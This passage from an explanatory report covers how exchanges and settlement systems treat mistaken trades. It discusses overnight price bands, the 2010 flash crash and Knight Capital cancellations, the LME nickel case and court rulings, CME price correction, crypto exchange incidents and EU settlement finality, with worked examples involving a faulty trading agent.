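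The daytime price bands do not apply overnight, so the exchanges proposed temporary ones. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved them in August, and they are expected to start on the same night as the new sessions. The upper band is 20 percent above the higher of two reference prices, the official close and the last sale as of 7:45 p.m., and the lower band is 20 percent below the lower of the two. A share that closed at $40 and last sold at $42 could therefore trade overnight between $32 and $50.40.

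These bands stay fixed all night, and reaching one does not trigger an automatic pause. The listing exchange can choose to halt trading in a share, and trading then does not resume until the overnight session ends.

For a large company's share at $40, with both overnight reference prices also at $40, the protections against paying too much are as follows:

| Session (Eastern Time) | Highest price the bands allow | Price from which an exchange can cancel |
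|---|---|---|
| Early, 4:00–9:30 a.m. | No bands | $44 |
| Regular, 9:30 a.m.–4:00 p.m. | $42, moving with the market | None, apart from the exceptions |
| Late, 4:00–8:00 p.m. | No bands | $44 |
| Overnight, 9:00 p.m.–4:00 a.m. | $48 | $44 |

An overnight purchase between $44 and $48 is within the bands, but an exchange could still cancel it. The 2022 change removed this mismatch from regular hours. The mismatch is far larger for cheap shares relative to their price, because the bands must be at least $3 from the reference price for any share that closed at $1 or more. A $2 share can trade as high as $5 overnight, although an exchange could cancel a purchase at $2.40 or more.

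The exchanges took the 20 percent figure from private venues already open at night, according to Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026). They used data from one of these venues, Blue Ocean, to estimate that the bands would affect less than 0.1 percent of volume. Blue Ocean already rejects orders more than 20 percent from its own reference price, so the exchanges had to use 18 percent as a stand-in. The estimate shows that normal overnight trading rarely comes near the limits, but it is little help in predicting what orders a faulty program might send.

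The exchanges chose to end the bands at 4 a.m. because they wanted prices to adjust freely to company results, which are often published before the market opens. As a result, protection against a faulty agent is weakest in the early morning and the evening, when there are no market-wide bands.

Neither exchange accepts market orders overnight, so an agent has to set a price limit, though the limit may be the mistake. Nasdaq also rejects most buy orders priced above the best current offer by more than 10 percent or $0.50, whichever is greater. This check applies in every session, but it would not have stopped the $50 purchase in the running example if the only seller was asking $50, because the agent's bid would have equaled the best offer.

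At 2 a.m., the 30-minute deadline is harder to meet. NYSE Arca has promised to have staff available overnight, but a customer also needs a broker who will answer. Late requests will seldom qualify for extra time. For a $40 share, the price would have to be above $52 to qualify, which is outside the overnight band.

A company that does not need its agent to trade at night can block it from doing so. NYSE Arca is offering a control that stops a firm's orders from executing in the overnight session. Nasdaq requires a separate connection for its night session, which a firm can decline to set up. Customers without their own exchange connections would have to ask their broker for a similar block. The exchanges hope to have moving, possibly narrower, overnight bands in place by the fourth quarter of 2027.

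## What was cancelled after the 2010 flash crash and the Knight Capital error

US exchanges applied the clearly erroneous rule after share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes on 6 May 2010. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades, although investigators found no sign that a mistaken order had set off the crash. They applied the rule again after a software fault at the broker Knight Capital produced four million unwanted trades on 1 August 2012, but let nearly all of those trades stand.

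### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Shares had been falling all day on worries about Greek government debt, and the fall steepened shortly after 2:30 p.m. Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, told Congress in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* that the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies lost 573 points in the five minutes to 2:47 p.m. It regained 543 of them in about a minute and a half.

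Staff of the SEC and the CFTC, the US futures regulator, investigated together. Their *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) describes heavy selling of E-mini futures, which are contracts on the S&P 500 share index. One trader accounted for about 9 percent of the volume between 2:32 and 2:51 p.m. and kept selling even as the price recovered. In their final report that September, the staffs said this trader used a program set to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace tied to trading volume and without regard to price. The program followed its instructions, but the instructions were unwise. At 2:45:28 p.m. the Chicago exchange's safeguards paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price then began to rise.

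Most shares fell roughly in line with the index, and about 86 percent of securities never traded as much as 10 percent below their 2:40 p.m. price. In the others, almost no buyers were left. Many investors had placed stop-loss orders, which turn into orders to sell at any available price once a share falls to a chosen level. With so few buyers, some of these orders probably reached stub quotes, the placeholder bids of a cent or so that dealers posted to satisfy a rule that they always quote a price. Bids for the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds. A few shares rose instead, and the auction house Sotheby's, at about $32 earlier that afternoon, briefly traded at $99,999.99.

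Bloomberg Law notes that the SEC approved a ban on stub quotes that November.

### How the exchanges chose 60 percent

As the market closed, officials from the exchanges agreed to cancel any trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price at least 60 percent away from the last trade at or before 2:40. Nobody had to file a request. Nasdaq announced that it would act "on its own motion", according to InvestmentNews' *No tech or system failures associated with yesterday's decline*.

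Schapiro first counted 286 securities with cancelled trades. A week later, the CFTC and SEC staffs put the total at 20,761 cancelled trades in 326 securities, out of 7,878 securities that had traded during the window. On an ordinary day that spring, the exchanges cancelled about 118 trades. The total covers the whole day, including about 2,500 trades made before 2:40 or after 3:00 p.m. The other 18,251 were roughly one in every 400 trades made during the twenty minutes.

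More than a third of the cancelled trades were at five cents a share or less. In total, the cancelled trades involved 5.6 million shares, worth $212 million at 2:40 p.m. prices. Of the 326 securities involved, 227 were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of investments and trade like company shares. None of the cancelled trades took place on the New York Stock Exchange itself, probably because it slowed trading in a share whenever the price moved sharply.

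If a share last traded at $40 by 2:40 p.m., a sale at $16 was exactly 60 percent below that reference price. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Changes Relating to Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2010) describes the threshold as "60% or more", so that sale was void. The staffs' final report gives the threshold as "more than 60%", under which it would have stood. A sale at $16.50 was 58.75 percent below the reference price and stood under either wording.

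Suppose two investors each had a stop-loss order for 1,000 shares, and one sold at $16 and the other at $16.50. If the share recovered to $40, the first investor, whose trade was cancelled, got back shares worth $40,000 and lost nothing. The second kept $16,500 in cash and was $23,500 worse off. The buyer at $16 gave up a gain of $24,000, while the buyer at $16.50 kept a gain of $23,500.

The 60 percent threshold that officials chose on 6 May was much higher than the exchanges' existing rule required. For events involving five or more securities, the rule set a threshold of 10 percent, which would have put the cutoff for a $40 share at $36, but it let officials choose a higher figure. The staffs described 60 percent as "relatively high" and said the exchanges typically used 10 to 20 percent when an error affected one or a few securities.

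### Who lost because of the line

The people hurt most directly were those who sold at very low prices that were still not low enough for their trades to be cancelled. Procter & Gamble's shares fell 36 percent, from more than $60 to $39.37, but no trades in it or the other 29 Dow companies were cancelled.

The staffs counted about 11,100 trades in exchange-traded funds during the window at prices more than 60 percent below the 2:40 p.m. level, and about 21,700 at prices between 10 and 60 percent below it. The exchanges cancelled almost none of the trades in the 10 to 60 percent range. Based on the staffs' grouping of trades into bands of ten percentage points, the sellers in that range received an estimated $46 million to $84 million less than their shares had been worth at 2:40 p.m.

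Cancellation also hurt traders who had made no error, particularly firms that had bought during the plunge and then offset the purchase elsewhere. Suppose a dealer bought 1,000 shares of the $40 company at $15 and sold them at $18 as the price began to recover. The dealer expected a $3,000 profit and no remaining position. But the purchase was 62.5 percent below the reference price and the sale was only 55 percent below, so the exchanges voided the purchase and let the sale stand. The dealer now had to deliver 1,000 shares it did not own. With the price back at $40, buying them would cost $40,000, while the sale brought in only $18,000.

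After the crash, several trading firms argued that exchanges should correct the price of a bad trade instead of cancelling it. Whether that would have helped this dealer depends on the corrected price. The table compares the options, using a value of $40 per share after the market recovered.

| Treatment of the $15 trade | Original seller | Dealer | Buyer at $18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands | −$25,000 | +$3,000 | +$22,000 |
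| Cancelled | $0 | −$22,000 | +$22,000 |
| Price changed to $16 | −$24,000 | +$2,000 | +$22,000 |
| Price changed to $38 | −$2,000 | −$20,000 | +$22,000 |

Cancellation protects the original seller almost entirely at the dealer's expense, while the person who bought at $18 keeps the whole windfall. Correcting the price just to the edge of the 60 percent line instead protects the dealer but does very little for the seller, and correcting it to near the market price does the reverse. With a price correction, unlike a cancellation, the dealer would have known that it had no open position, but someone would still have to bear the loss.

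A hedge on another market could also remain in place after the stock trade was cancelled. CME Group reported that nobody had cancelled or disputed a trade in its stock index futures. Suppose a firm bought 1,000 shares of an index fund at $15, when the fund's holdings were worth $38 a share, and sold $38,000 of futures to protect itself against a further fall in the market. If the stock exchanges later voided the purchase, the firm would be left with only the futures. It would have lost about $2,000 on them by the time the fund's value returned to $40, and it would keep losing money as long as the market rose. If both trades had stood, it would have been ahead by about $23,000.

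Some options exchanges did not cancel trades until the next day, according to Schapiro, so a firm that had hedged an option with shares might have ended the day believing the shares still offset the option. The cancellations also delayed end-of-day processing at the clearing house NSCC, although its members made all their payments on time the next morning.

### What regulators objected to

The SEC mainly criticized how the exchanges had reached the figure. It wrote that the process was "not sufficiently clear or transparent to market participants" and had added to the confusion of the day. For the last hour of trading, firms knew the prices of their trades but not which ones would be cancelled. For example, a dealer who had bought the $40 share at $20 would lose the purchase under a 10 percent threshold but keep it under a 60 percent one.

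BATS, one of the exchanges, told the SEC that the delay came from agreeing on the percentage, not from choosing the 2:40 p.m. reference point.

The amendments that the SEC approved in September 2010 removed most of that choice and set the 30 percent threshold that still applies to events in 20 or more securities. Had that threshold applied on 6 May, exchanges would have cancelled sales of the $40 share at $28 or less, along with about 4,300 more of the trades in exchange-traded funds. About 17,300 others, at prices 10 to 30 percent down, would still have stood. A lower threshold helps more sellers, but it also cancels more purchases that dealers may already have hedged or resold.

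Two other changes mattered in 2012. Exchanges could no longer go outside the thresholds because of "extraordinary market conditions". They could still do so after a system malfunction, but only if the fault was in an exchange's own system, not in a trading firm's software.

Nine firms and trade groups sent comments. One fund trade group worried that a trader could manipulate the rule by causing an erroneous trade in one more security, which would push an event into the 30 percent category and let trades at worse prices stand. The SEC replied that it would pursue manipulation and keep the thresholds under review. Four commenters, including Knight Capital, wanted prices adjusted instead of trades cancelled. Knight Capital also favoured general principles over numerical thresholds, especially for rarely traded shares and after major news.

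### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, for itself and its customers. The SEC's October 2013 order against the firm describes in detail how its software failed.

The program at fault split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to the exchanges. It was supposed to stop once the smaller orders had filled the customer's order. An old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, was still on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the part of the code that counted completed shares and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. If anyone switched Power Peg on, it would keep sending orders even after the customer's order had been filled.

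In July 2012 Knight prepared for the New York Stock Exchange's new program for retail orders. Its engineers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the signal, or flag, that had once activated it. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached all eight servers. Seven handled them correctly, but the one without the new code started Power Peg and kept sending out smaller orders.

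Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in Power Peg, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. After trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This made the problem worse because the flag then activated the old function on those servers too.

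Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then, 212 customer orders had led to more than four million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies and funds. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 of them, and sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought in the other 74. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

### Why the exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks

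The exchanges applied the threshold for large events, which they had extended well beyond its original trial period. They cancelled trades at prices 30 percent or more from the day's opening price, and only six stocks had moved that far. One was Wizzard Software, a small company whose shares had risen from about $3.50 to more than $14.

In most of the other stocks, Knight had paid somewhat too much or sold somewhat too cheaply a very large number of times. According to the SEC order, Knight made more than a fifth of all trades by volume in 75 stocks whose prices moved more than 5 percent. In 37 of those, it accounted for over half the volume and the price moved more than 10 percent. Knight eventually lost about 7 percent of the $6.65 billion in positions it was holding when the orders stopped, and the cancellation threshold was more than four times that percentage.

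If a stock opened at $20 and Knight's program pushed it up to $23, the highest purchases were 15 percent above the opening price. If the fault had affected only that stock, the threshold would have been 10 percent, and an exchange willing to measure from the opening price could have cancelled purchases at $22 or more. But the fault affected 154 securities, so the cutoff was $26 and every purchase of the stock stood.

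Even the lower threshold might not have helped much if officials had followed the normal practice of comparing each trade with the one before, because the price rose in small steps. A purchase at $22.01 is not obviously wrong when the last one was at $22.00.

According to press reports at the time, Knight's chief executive asked Schapiro to let the exchanges cancel more of the trades, and she refused because the post-2010 rules did not allow it.

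Knight therefore had to sell the shares it had bought and buy back those it had sold, which locked in the loss. It reduced the positions in the market during the day, where its own trades would have tended to push prices further against it. Goldman Sachs reportedly took over most of the remaining positions that evening at a discount.

Knight could not bear the loss alone, and within a week a group of investors put in $400 million in return for securities convertible into a large majority of the company. The following year Knight merged with Getco, a trading firm that had also asked the SEC in 2010 for price adjustments. Knight also paid a $12 million penalty because the SEC found it had broken a rule requiring brokers to have controls that stop erroneous orders before they reach an exchange.

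### Price, not fault or size

| | 6 May 2010 | 1 August 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Heavy selling as buyers withdrew; no mistaken order found | A software fault at one broker |
| Threshold | 60% from the last trade by 2:40 p.m. | 30% from the opening price |
| Securities with cancelled trades | 326 | 6 |

In both 2010 and 2012, the test for cancelling a trade was how far the price had moved, regardless of whether an error had caused the trade or how much was lost. The stop-loss orders of 2010 were mostly deliberate and worked as designed, yet someone whose order sold 100 Accenture shares for a dollar in total got back shares worth about $4,000. In 2012 nobody disputed that a machine had malfunctioned, but Knight could recover only a small part of a loss that nearly destroyed it.

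Knight arguably deserved more help. Its trades were clearly unintended, much of the money went to traders who happened to be on the other side, and the failure of such a large broker could have harmed its customers. But a seller who received $20.60 for a share that opened at $20 had no reason to suspect an error, and cancelling four million trades would have left many dealers in the same position as the one who bought at $15 in 2010. Also, only Knight could have prevented the fault, by checking the eighth server.

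The refusal seems right for those reasons, though it left Knight's counterparties with gains they had done little to earn. The same reasons make the 60 percent threshold of 2010 harder to defend. Someone who bought a $40 share at $17 during the crash had good reason to suspect an error, yet the exchanges let the purchase stand.

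## Markets where the operator decides whether trades stand

Knight Capital could not get more of its trades cancelled because US rules had fixed in advance how far a trade's price had to move to qualify. Elsewhere, the market's operator often decides whether trades stand. On 8 March 2022, the London Metal Exchange (LME) cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight, and the English courts upheld its decision. In November 2026, the crypto exchange Kraken let stand bitcoin sales made at about 71 percent below the wider market price. Futures exchanges such as CME fall between fixed rules and operator discretion. They publish a price range within which trades normally stand, and they usually correct the price of trades outside it.

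### The nickel price on 8 March 2022

The London Metal Exchange (LME) is one of the world's largest markets for industrial metals. Its most heavily traded nickel contract, for delivery in three months, closed at $28,919 a tonne on Friday 4 March 2022 and at $48,078 on Monday, as traders feared that the war in Ukraine would cut supplies. On Tuesday the price more than doubled, reaching $101,365 at 6:08 a.m., then fell back to about $80,000.

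Later investigation pointed to a short squeeze. Several firms, including the Chinese nickel user Tsingshan, had large short positions, which lose money when the price rises. As they bought nickel contracts to limit their losses, they pushed the price higher. Many of these positions were in private deals outside the exchange, where the LME could not see them.

The LME's chief executive, Matthew Chamberlain, woke at about 5:30 a.m. By 5:50 he had concluded that the market was disorderly, because he could find no news to explain the rise in nickel prices, according to the Court of Appeal's *Elliott Associates v The London Metal Exchange* (2024). The LME stopped nickel trading at 8:15 a.m. and announced at 12:05 p.m. that it was cancelling the day's trades. They were worth an estimated $12 billion, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal upholds dismissal of claims for nickel trading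 losses* (2024).

### Why the LME cancelled the trades

The LME's clearing house, LME Clear, collects deposits called margin from its members to cover what it would lose if they defaulted. When the price rises by $1,000 a tonne, a member with a short position of 100 tonnes has to provide roughly another $100,000.

Margin calls on Monday had totalled about $7 billion, and three members had missed the first deadline. LME Clear calculated that Tuesday's call would be $19.75 billion at a nickel price of $80,000, and it expected at least five members to default. When trading resumed, it would have had to buy nickel to close their short positions. Its chief executive used the term "death spiral" for what could follow, because the buying would have raised the price and might have caused further defaults.

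Executives discussed four options at 9 a.m.:

| Option | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Let the trades stand and base margin on that morning's prices | A $19.75 billion call and several defaults |
| Let the trades stand and base margin on Monday's close | A call of only $570 million, which might leave LME Clear with too little collateral |
| Let the trades stand at adjusted prices | Traders would be bound to prices they had not agreed |
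| Cancel the trades | Traders who had sold at high prices would lose their profits |

They chose to cancel the trades. Nobody at the meeting could say when the market had become disorderly, so Chamberlain went back to Monday's close, the last point at which he thought it was still orderly. A seller of one standard 6-tonne contract at $80,000 a tonne lost a sale worth about $191,500 more than it would have been at Monday's closing price.

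The LME relied on its Trading Regulation 22, under which it "may cancel, vary or correct any Agreed Trade or Contract" where it considers this appropriate. Both sides in the later court case accepted that the power applies only in exceptional cases, because the legislation behind the rule includes that limit. The rule sets no percentage threshold. If the LME had used the 30 percent threshold for large events in US shares, measured from Monday's close, sales below about $62,500 would have stood, including most of the trading before 4:49 a.m., when the price reached about $60,000.

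### The case for letting the trades stand

The hedge fund Elliott had correctly predicted in 2021 that the price of nickel would rise, and had bought options to buy it at $23,000 to $27,000 a tonne. It agreed a series of trades, mostly sales, between 4:23 and 8:07 that morning and put its lost profit at $456 million. The trading firm Jane Street claimed about $15 million, according to The Independent's *US hedge fund loses £360m legal challenge against London Metal Exchange*. Both sued the LME and LME Clear.

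Their case was strong because nobody had made a mistake, and willing buyers and sellers had agreed each price. Jane Street said that market participants should be able to trust an exchange to respect trades made in good faith (Tobin and Desai, 2023, *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades*). There is also an economic argument against cancellation. A short squeeze ends when enough people are willing to sell, and traders will be less willing if the exchange may later take away their profits.

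The LME had also contributed to the price rise. Its staff turned off its price bands at 4:49 a.m. because traders were confirming that the high prices were intentional, and the steepest part of the rise followed. The exchange let these trades through as genuine, then cancelled them a few hours later because the prices were not meaningful.

Cancelling every trade since midnight was hard to justify because Chamberlain had not judged the market disorderly until about 5:50. According to the Court of Appeal, Elliott argued that the decision was unlawful because Chamberlain had not established when the disorder began.

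Elliott also argued that keeping the trades and basing margin on Monday's close would have been less drastic. This would have required $570 million in extra margin instead of $19.75 billion, and LME Clear's rules allowed it to amend prices it thought did not reflect the market.

The LME did not give Elliott a hearing before the decision either. Members worried about their margin calls had telephoned Chamberlain that morning, and at least one had urged him to cancel the trades. Elliott thought the LME was protecting those members at the expense of traders who had done nothing wrong.

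### Why the courts upheld the cancellation

In 2023, two High Court judges rejected all the claims in *Elliott Associates and Jane Street Global Trading v The London Metal Exchange*. Elliott appealed and lost in October 2024. The courts considered whether the LME had acted lawfully, fairly and rationally, which is an easier test to meet than whether it had made the best decision.

The appeal judges held that an extreme price rise with no apparent explanation was enough to show disorder. Chamberlain did not have time to investigate its cause or exactly when the disorder began, and learning of a short squeeze would only have confirmed his view. He would still have needed to act if he had known that the price bands were off.

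The judges considered the lack of a hearing and noted that the 8:15 notice had warned traders that trades might be reversed. Hearing everyone could have delayed the decision until the next day while LME Clear remained exposed to defaults. They thought Elliott had not identified anything it could have said to change the result.

The judges also accepted that margin based on Monday's close of $48,078 would not have protected LME Clear. If it let trades at up to $100,000 stand and members then defaulted, its liability might be calculated from those prices, and the margin could fall well short.

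This is probably the weakest part of the ruling. Cancelling the morning's trades did not remove the short positions that members already held, and LME Clear used Monday's close to set margin on those positions until trading resumed on 16 March. Members met the 8 March call on that basis without defaulting. The judges considered this irrelevant because the morning's trades no longer existed by then. But nickel could have reopened at a much higher price with or without the cancellation, so cancelling the trades removed only part of the risk.

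Elliott could win damages only by showing a breach of its human rights, because a UK statute otherwise protects exchanges from damages claims when they act as regulators in good faith. Elliott relied on the right to peaceful enjoyment of possessions. The Court of Appeal accepted that its trades counted as possessions even though they had not finished clearing. But the trades had always been subject to the LME's power to cancel, so using that power lawfully did not interfere with Elliott's rights. A trader who accepts a market's rules therefore has only a conditional right to keep an executed trade.

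In January 2025, the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal because it raised no arguable point of law, according to Financial News' *Elliott denied LME nickel crisis appeal at Supreme Court*. Three other groups of claimants then dropped their cases, according to LME's *Judicial review*.

### The fine over the price bands

Two months later, the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, fined the LME £9.2 million, its first penalty against a UK exchange. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) describes a small team in Hong Kong that monitored trading overnight. The LME had trained the team to see the price bands as protection against typing errors and rogue algorithms, so when traders confirmed that their orders were genuine, staff widened the bands and eventually switched them off. Nobody alerted senior managers. The price later rose by 44 percent in 24 minutes.

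The LME accepted that faults in its systems had let the price rise faster, according to Markets Media's *First FCA enforcement and fine against a Recognised Investment Exchange*. Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025) reports that the LME also pointed out that the FCA had not found that the bands could have prevented the disorder.

By 9 a.m. on 8 March, cancelling the trades may well have been the least bad option. But the exchange was partly responsible for the lack of better ones. Traders who had followed its rules bore the cost, and the fine did not restore their trades.

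After the crisis, the LME limited daily price moves to 15 percent from the previous close. If that limit had already been in place, nickel could not have gone above about $33,260 on the Monday or $38,250 on the Tuesday. Short sellers might have been unable to buy at any permitted price, but the exchange would have had no trades at $100,000 to cancel.

### What the LME does about ordinary errors

The owner of a faulty agent would normally have to use a different LME rule, Trading Regulation 13. It lets a participant who makes a mistake on the electronic platform ask the exchange to contact the other side. If the other side refuses to cancel, the trade stands unless the exchange decides to void it or change its price under its published error policy.

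The LME did set numerical limits on cancelling error trades. The FCA describes "No Cancellation Ranges", dollar amounts around the market price within which members could not cancel such trades. An agent that mistakenly bought nickel slightly above the market price would therefore not have been able to get the trade cancelled, however obvious the mistake.

### Correcting the price instead of cancelling

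CME has a similar range for futures, but it usually corrects the price of trades outside the range. Under CME Group's *Trading Qualifications and Practices*, anyone who wants a review must telephone the exchange's control centre, not email it, within eight minutes of the trade. Staff can also start a review themselves or refuse one, for example because the market is volatile or important news has just come out.

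The staff estimate the contract's fair market value at the time of the trade, using evidence such as the last trade and prices in related markets. If the fair value is *F* and the published range is *R*, any trade priced between *F* − *R* and *F* + *R* stands. The staff normally change a higher price to *F* + *R* and a lower one to *F* − *R*, but they may cancel the trades instead if several parties, prices or contracts are involved.

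GME, a Gulf exchange that partners with CME, lists a range of $1 a barrel for Oman crude oil futures in its *Non-Reviewable Range*. Suppose an agent buys 1,000 barrels at $75 each when they are worth $70 each. CME's formula would change the price to $71, cutting the loss from $5,000 to $1,000. If the agent had paid $70.90, the trade would have stood and the agent would have lost $900.

A buyer who pays a price *P* above fair value *F* for *Q* barrels loses *Q* × min(*P* − *F*, *R*), where *R* is the distance from fair value to the edge of the range. The loss grows with the error until the price reaches the edge of the range, and then stays the same. This avoids the jump in the US share rules, where paying one cent more could make an entire loss recoverable.

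Price correction also avoids the unwanted positions that cancellation can create. When CME made correction its main remedy in 2009, it told its regulator, the CFTC, that it wanted to protect the party that had not made the error. CME Group's *Revisions to Rules 587, 588 and 622* (2010) replaced the word "bust" with "cancel" and renamed the "no-bust" range "non-reviewable".

The owner of the agent may still have to compensate the other side. Suppose the seller sold at $75 and bought replacement barrels at $73 before the market settled. When the exchange changes the sale price to $71, the seller's expected $2,000 profit becomes a $2,000 loss. The seller has five business days to claim that loss from whoever entered the mistaken order, except for any part the seller could have avoided by taking reasonable steps. CME also charges a $1,000 fee. The owner's total cost could then be $4,000, only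 $1,000 less than if the original price had stood.

CME's error rule has no provision for the two sides to cancel or reprice a trade inside the range by agreement, and CME restricts prearranged trades that would reverse it, so even a willing counterparty may be unable to help. Outside the range, the two sides can agree to cancel a trade instead of accepting a corrected price, if the exchange approves.

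CME's staff can change or cancel any trade, even one inside the range, if they believe that letting it stand could seriously harm the integrity of the market, and their decision is final. They can also cancel trades inside the range when a fault in CME's own systems created or altered an order. The federal regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Real-time market monitoring* requires US futures exchanges to have the power to correct or cancel trades, under standards that are "clear, fair, and publicly available".

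Price correction works best when one order is wrong and the rest of the market is functioning. CME's formula would have been difficult to apply to nickel on 8 March because it requires a reliable estimate of fair value, and the appeal judges found that there was no current market price that morning. Using Monday's close would have been simple, but it would have forced people who had sold at $80,000 to accept about $48,000.

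### Kraken and the cheap bitcoin

On 21 November 2026, Kraken had a usable market price for bitcoin but let trades far below it stand. Heavy selling had begun in its Canadian-dollar markets the previous evening. In the 15 minutes from 08:00 UTC, bitcoin fell to C$24,250 (about US$16,900), according to Cole (2026) in *Bitcoin Crashes to $17K on Kraken as Exchange Refuses to Reverse Trades*. That was about 71 percent below bitcoin's US-dollar price.

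An analysis of Kraken's trade records found 122 sales in that period at prices below the equivalent of $20,000 per bitcoin, totaling 10.69 bitcoin. A discount of 71 percent implies a price of about $58,000 on the wider market, so the sellers received at least $400,000 less than their coins were worth elsewhere.

Kraken said its platform had processed orders correctly and that it had found no evidence of a breach. It confirmed it would not reverse completed trades. It did not identify a trader or program as the cause.

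If Kraken reverses trades only when its own platform fails, the owner of a faulty agent is unlikely to get a trade reversed. An agent that sold one bitcoin at $16,900 would have lost its owner about $41,000, even though the exchange processed the order correctly. A price limit on the order would have prevented the sale.

Kraken had a reasonable case for letting the trades stand, since some buyers may have resold the bitcoin or moved it off the exchange within minutes. But repricing the trades might have been fairer, because the buyers had paid less than a third of the normal price. US share exchanges cancelled trades at smaller discounts in 2010.

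### Losses from one SK Hynix trade

In July 2026, a mistaken share sale in South Korea caused heavy losses in a separate crypto market. Trade.xyz runs a contract that lets people bet on the share price of the chipmaker SK Hynix. The contract trades on Hyperliquid, a blockchain-based trading system, and gets its prices from an automated feed called an oracle.

At 8 a.m. on 28 July, one SK Hynix share sold on the Korean exchange Nextrade for 1,272,000 won, about 29 percent below the previous close. There were almost no buyers at that hour, according to a Chinese news report by 董, *一股SK海力士“乌龙单”引发的链上血案*. About four seconds later, an on-chain price oracle lowered its price for the share from $1,131.40 to $954.99. The share recovered most of the loss within about two minutes.

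By then, the system had started closing customers' positions. Many customers had borrowed to increase their bets, with a smaller sum as collateral. If the collateral is a tenth of the position, a 10 percent fall in price wipes it out, so the system sells the position automatically. Traders call this liquidation. Trade.xyz limited sudden moves to 10 percent but allowed the limit to reset once. Two falls of 10 percent leave 81 percent of the original price, so the contract could fall by up to 19 percent, and it fell by 17.9 percent.

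An analysis of blockchain records counted 960 liquidated accounts with positions of $57.4 million and losses of about $17.3 million. Another 100 accounts that had bet on a fall made about $10.8 million.

Hyperliquid's co-founder said that independent teams run markets on its network and that Trade.xyz was investigating. Trade.xyz had to maintain a deposit worth about $27.4 million. The network's operators could vote to destroy the deposit as a penalty, but none of it would go to customers. Hyperliquid had intervened before. 董 notes that in March 2025 it closed positions in the JELLY token at a price it chose.

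Trade.xyz had not proposed any compensation when 董 reported on the losses. If it paid customers from its own funds, it would not have to recover the other traders' gains, which they might already have withdrawn or used for new trades.

Fair compensation is hard to determine because SK Hynix shares fell by about 15 percent in regular trading later that day. A trader whose collateral was a tenth of the position would probably have lost that collateral anyway, unless they had sold or added money in time. Refunding the whole loss could leave that trader better off than if the error had never happened, but paying nothing would not compensate them for losing the hours in which they could have closed the position.

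## What settlement finality laws protect from reversal

Once a trade or payment has settled, finality law prevents anyone from revoking the transfer, even if one of the banks involved has gone bankrupt. The law usually does not determine who should end up with the money. A company that pays €1 million by mistake may be unable to revoke the payment but still able to sue the recipient for that amount.

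Lawmakers wrote settlement finality laws mainly for bankruptcies, not mistakes. Under the zero-hour rule that some European countries used to have, an order closing a bank took effect from the start of that day. If a court closed a bank at 4 p.m., the liquidator could treat every payment it had made since midnight as void and demand the money back. The banks that had received those payments would already have passed much of the money on, so one failure could cause others.

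### The EU directive

The European Union's *Directive 98/26/EC on settlement finality in payment and securities settlement systems* (1998) removed this risk for designated systems, which are payment, clearing and securities settlement systems that a member state has approved for protection and reported to ESMA. A system normally must have at least three participants, follow common rules and be governed by the law of a member state. The participants are mostly banks, investment firms and clearing houses, and since 2024 they can include payment companies. A transfer between two customers of the same bank may never enter such a system. If it doesn't, the directive does not apply, and the bank's terms and national law determine whether the bank can reverse the transfer.

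Protection starts when a transfer order, a participant's instruction to pay money or transfer securities, enters the system. An order that enters before insolvency proceedings open binds everyone, including the liquidator. Proceedings open when the court or authority hands down its decision, not at the previous midnight, and they cannot retroactively change a participant's rights and obligations in the system.

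Orders that arrive slightly too late get weaker protection. Suppose a court closes a bank at 2:00 p.m. and one of its payment orders enters the system at 2:05. If the system carries out the order that business day, the order is binding only if the operator can prove that it neither knew nor had reason to know of the court's decision when the order became irrevocable.

An order can enter the system before it becomes irrevocable. The system's rules set the moment from which neither a participant nor a third party, such as the customer whose money it was, may revoke the order. The directive counts the system's operator as a participant, so the operator appears to be bound as well.

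On T2S, the platform on which many European securities depositories settle, an instruction enters the system when the platform validates it and becomes irrevocable when it matches the other side's instruction. After that, both sides have to agree to cancel it. Someone who has sent securities to the wrong place should therefore first ask the broker whether the instruction has matched. The answer should be easy to find, because EU law requires depositories to define the moments of entry and irrevocability and disclose their finality rules, according to Better Regulation's *Article 39 Settlement finality*.

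### A €1 million payment that is final at noon

Suppose a company's AI agent pays a €1 million invoice that the company has already paid. At 11:58 a.m., the order from the company's bank enters a designated payment system, and a minute later the order becomes irrevocable. At noon the system moves €1 million to the supplier's bank, which credits the supplier. The company discovers the mistake at 3 p.m.

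By then neither the company nor its bank can withdraw the payment. The bank can ask for a recall, but suppose the supplier refuses. The following Tuesday, the company sues the supplier for €1 million, arguing that it owed nothing more.

The directive does not prevent this claim, as long as the claim does not unwind netting or revoke the order. Its preamble (in the copy on the CFTC's website) preserves any legal right to "recovery or restitution" after an order has entered a system, and gives fraud and technical error as examples. If the company wins, the supplier pays it €1 million in a new transfer, and the noon payment stays on both banks' books.

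Any right the company has to the money has to come from national law, not from the preamble itself, and the supplier may have a defence.

A claim against the supplier is also worth less than the money itself. If the supplier goes bankrupt before repaying, the company will probably rank with the other ordinary creditors, unless national law gives it a stronger claim. If those creditors receive 10 cents on the euro, the company recovers €100,000 of its €1 million.

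If the company's own bank fails at 4 p.m. on the first Tuesday, the payment still stands. Reversing it would hardly help the company, because the €1 million would go back to a failed bank.

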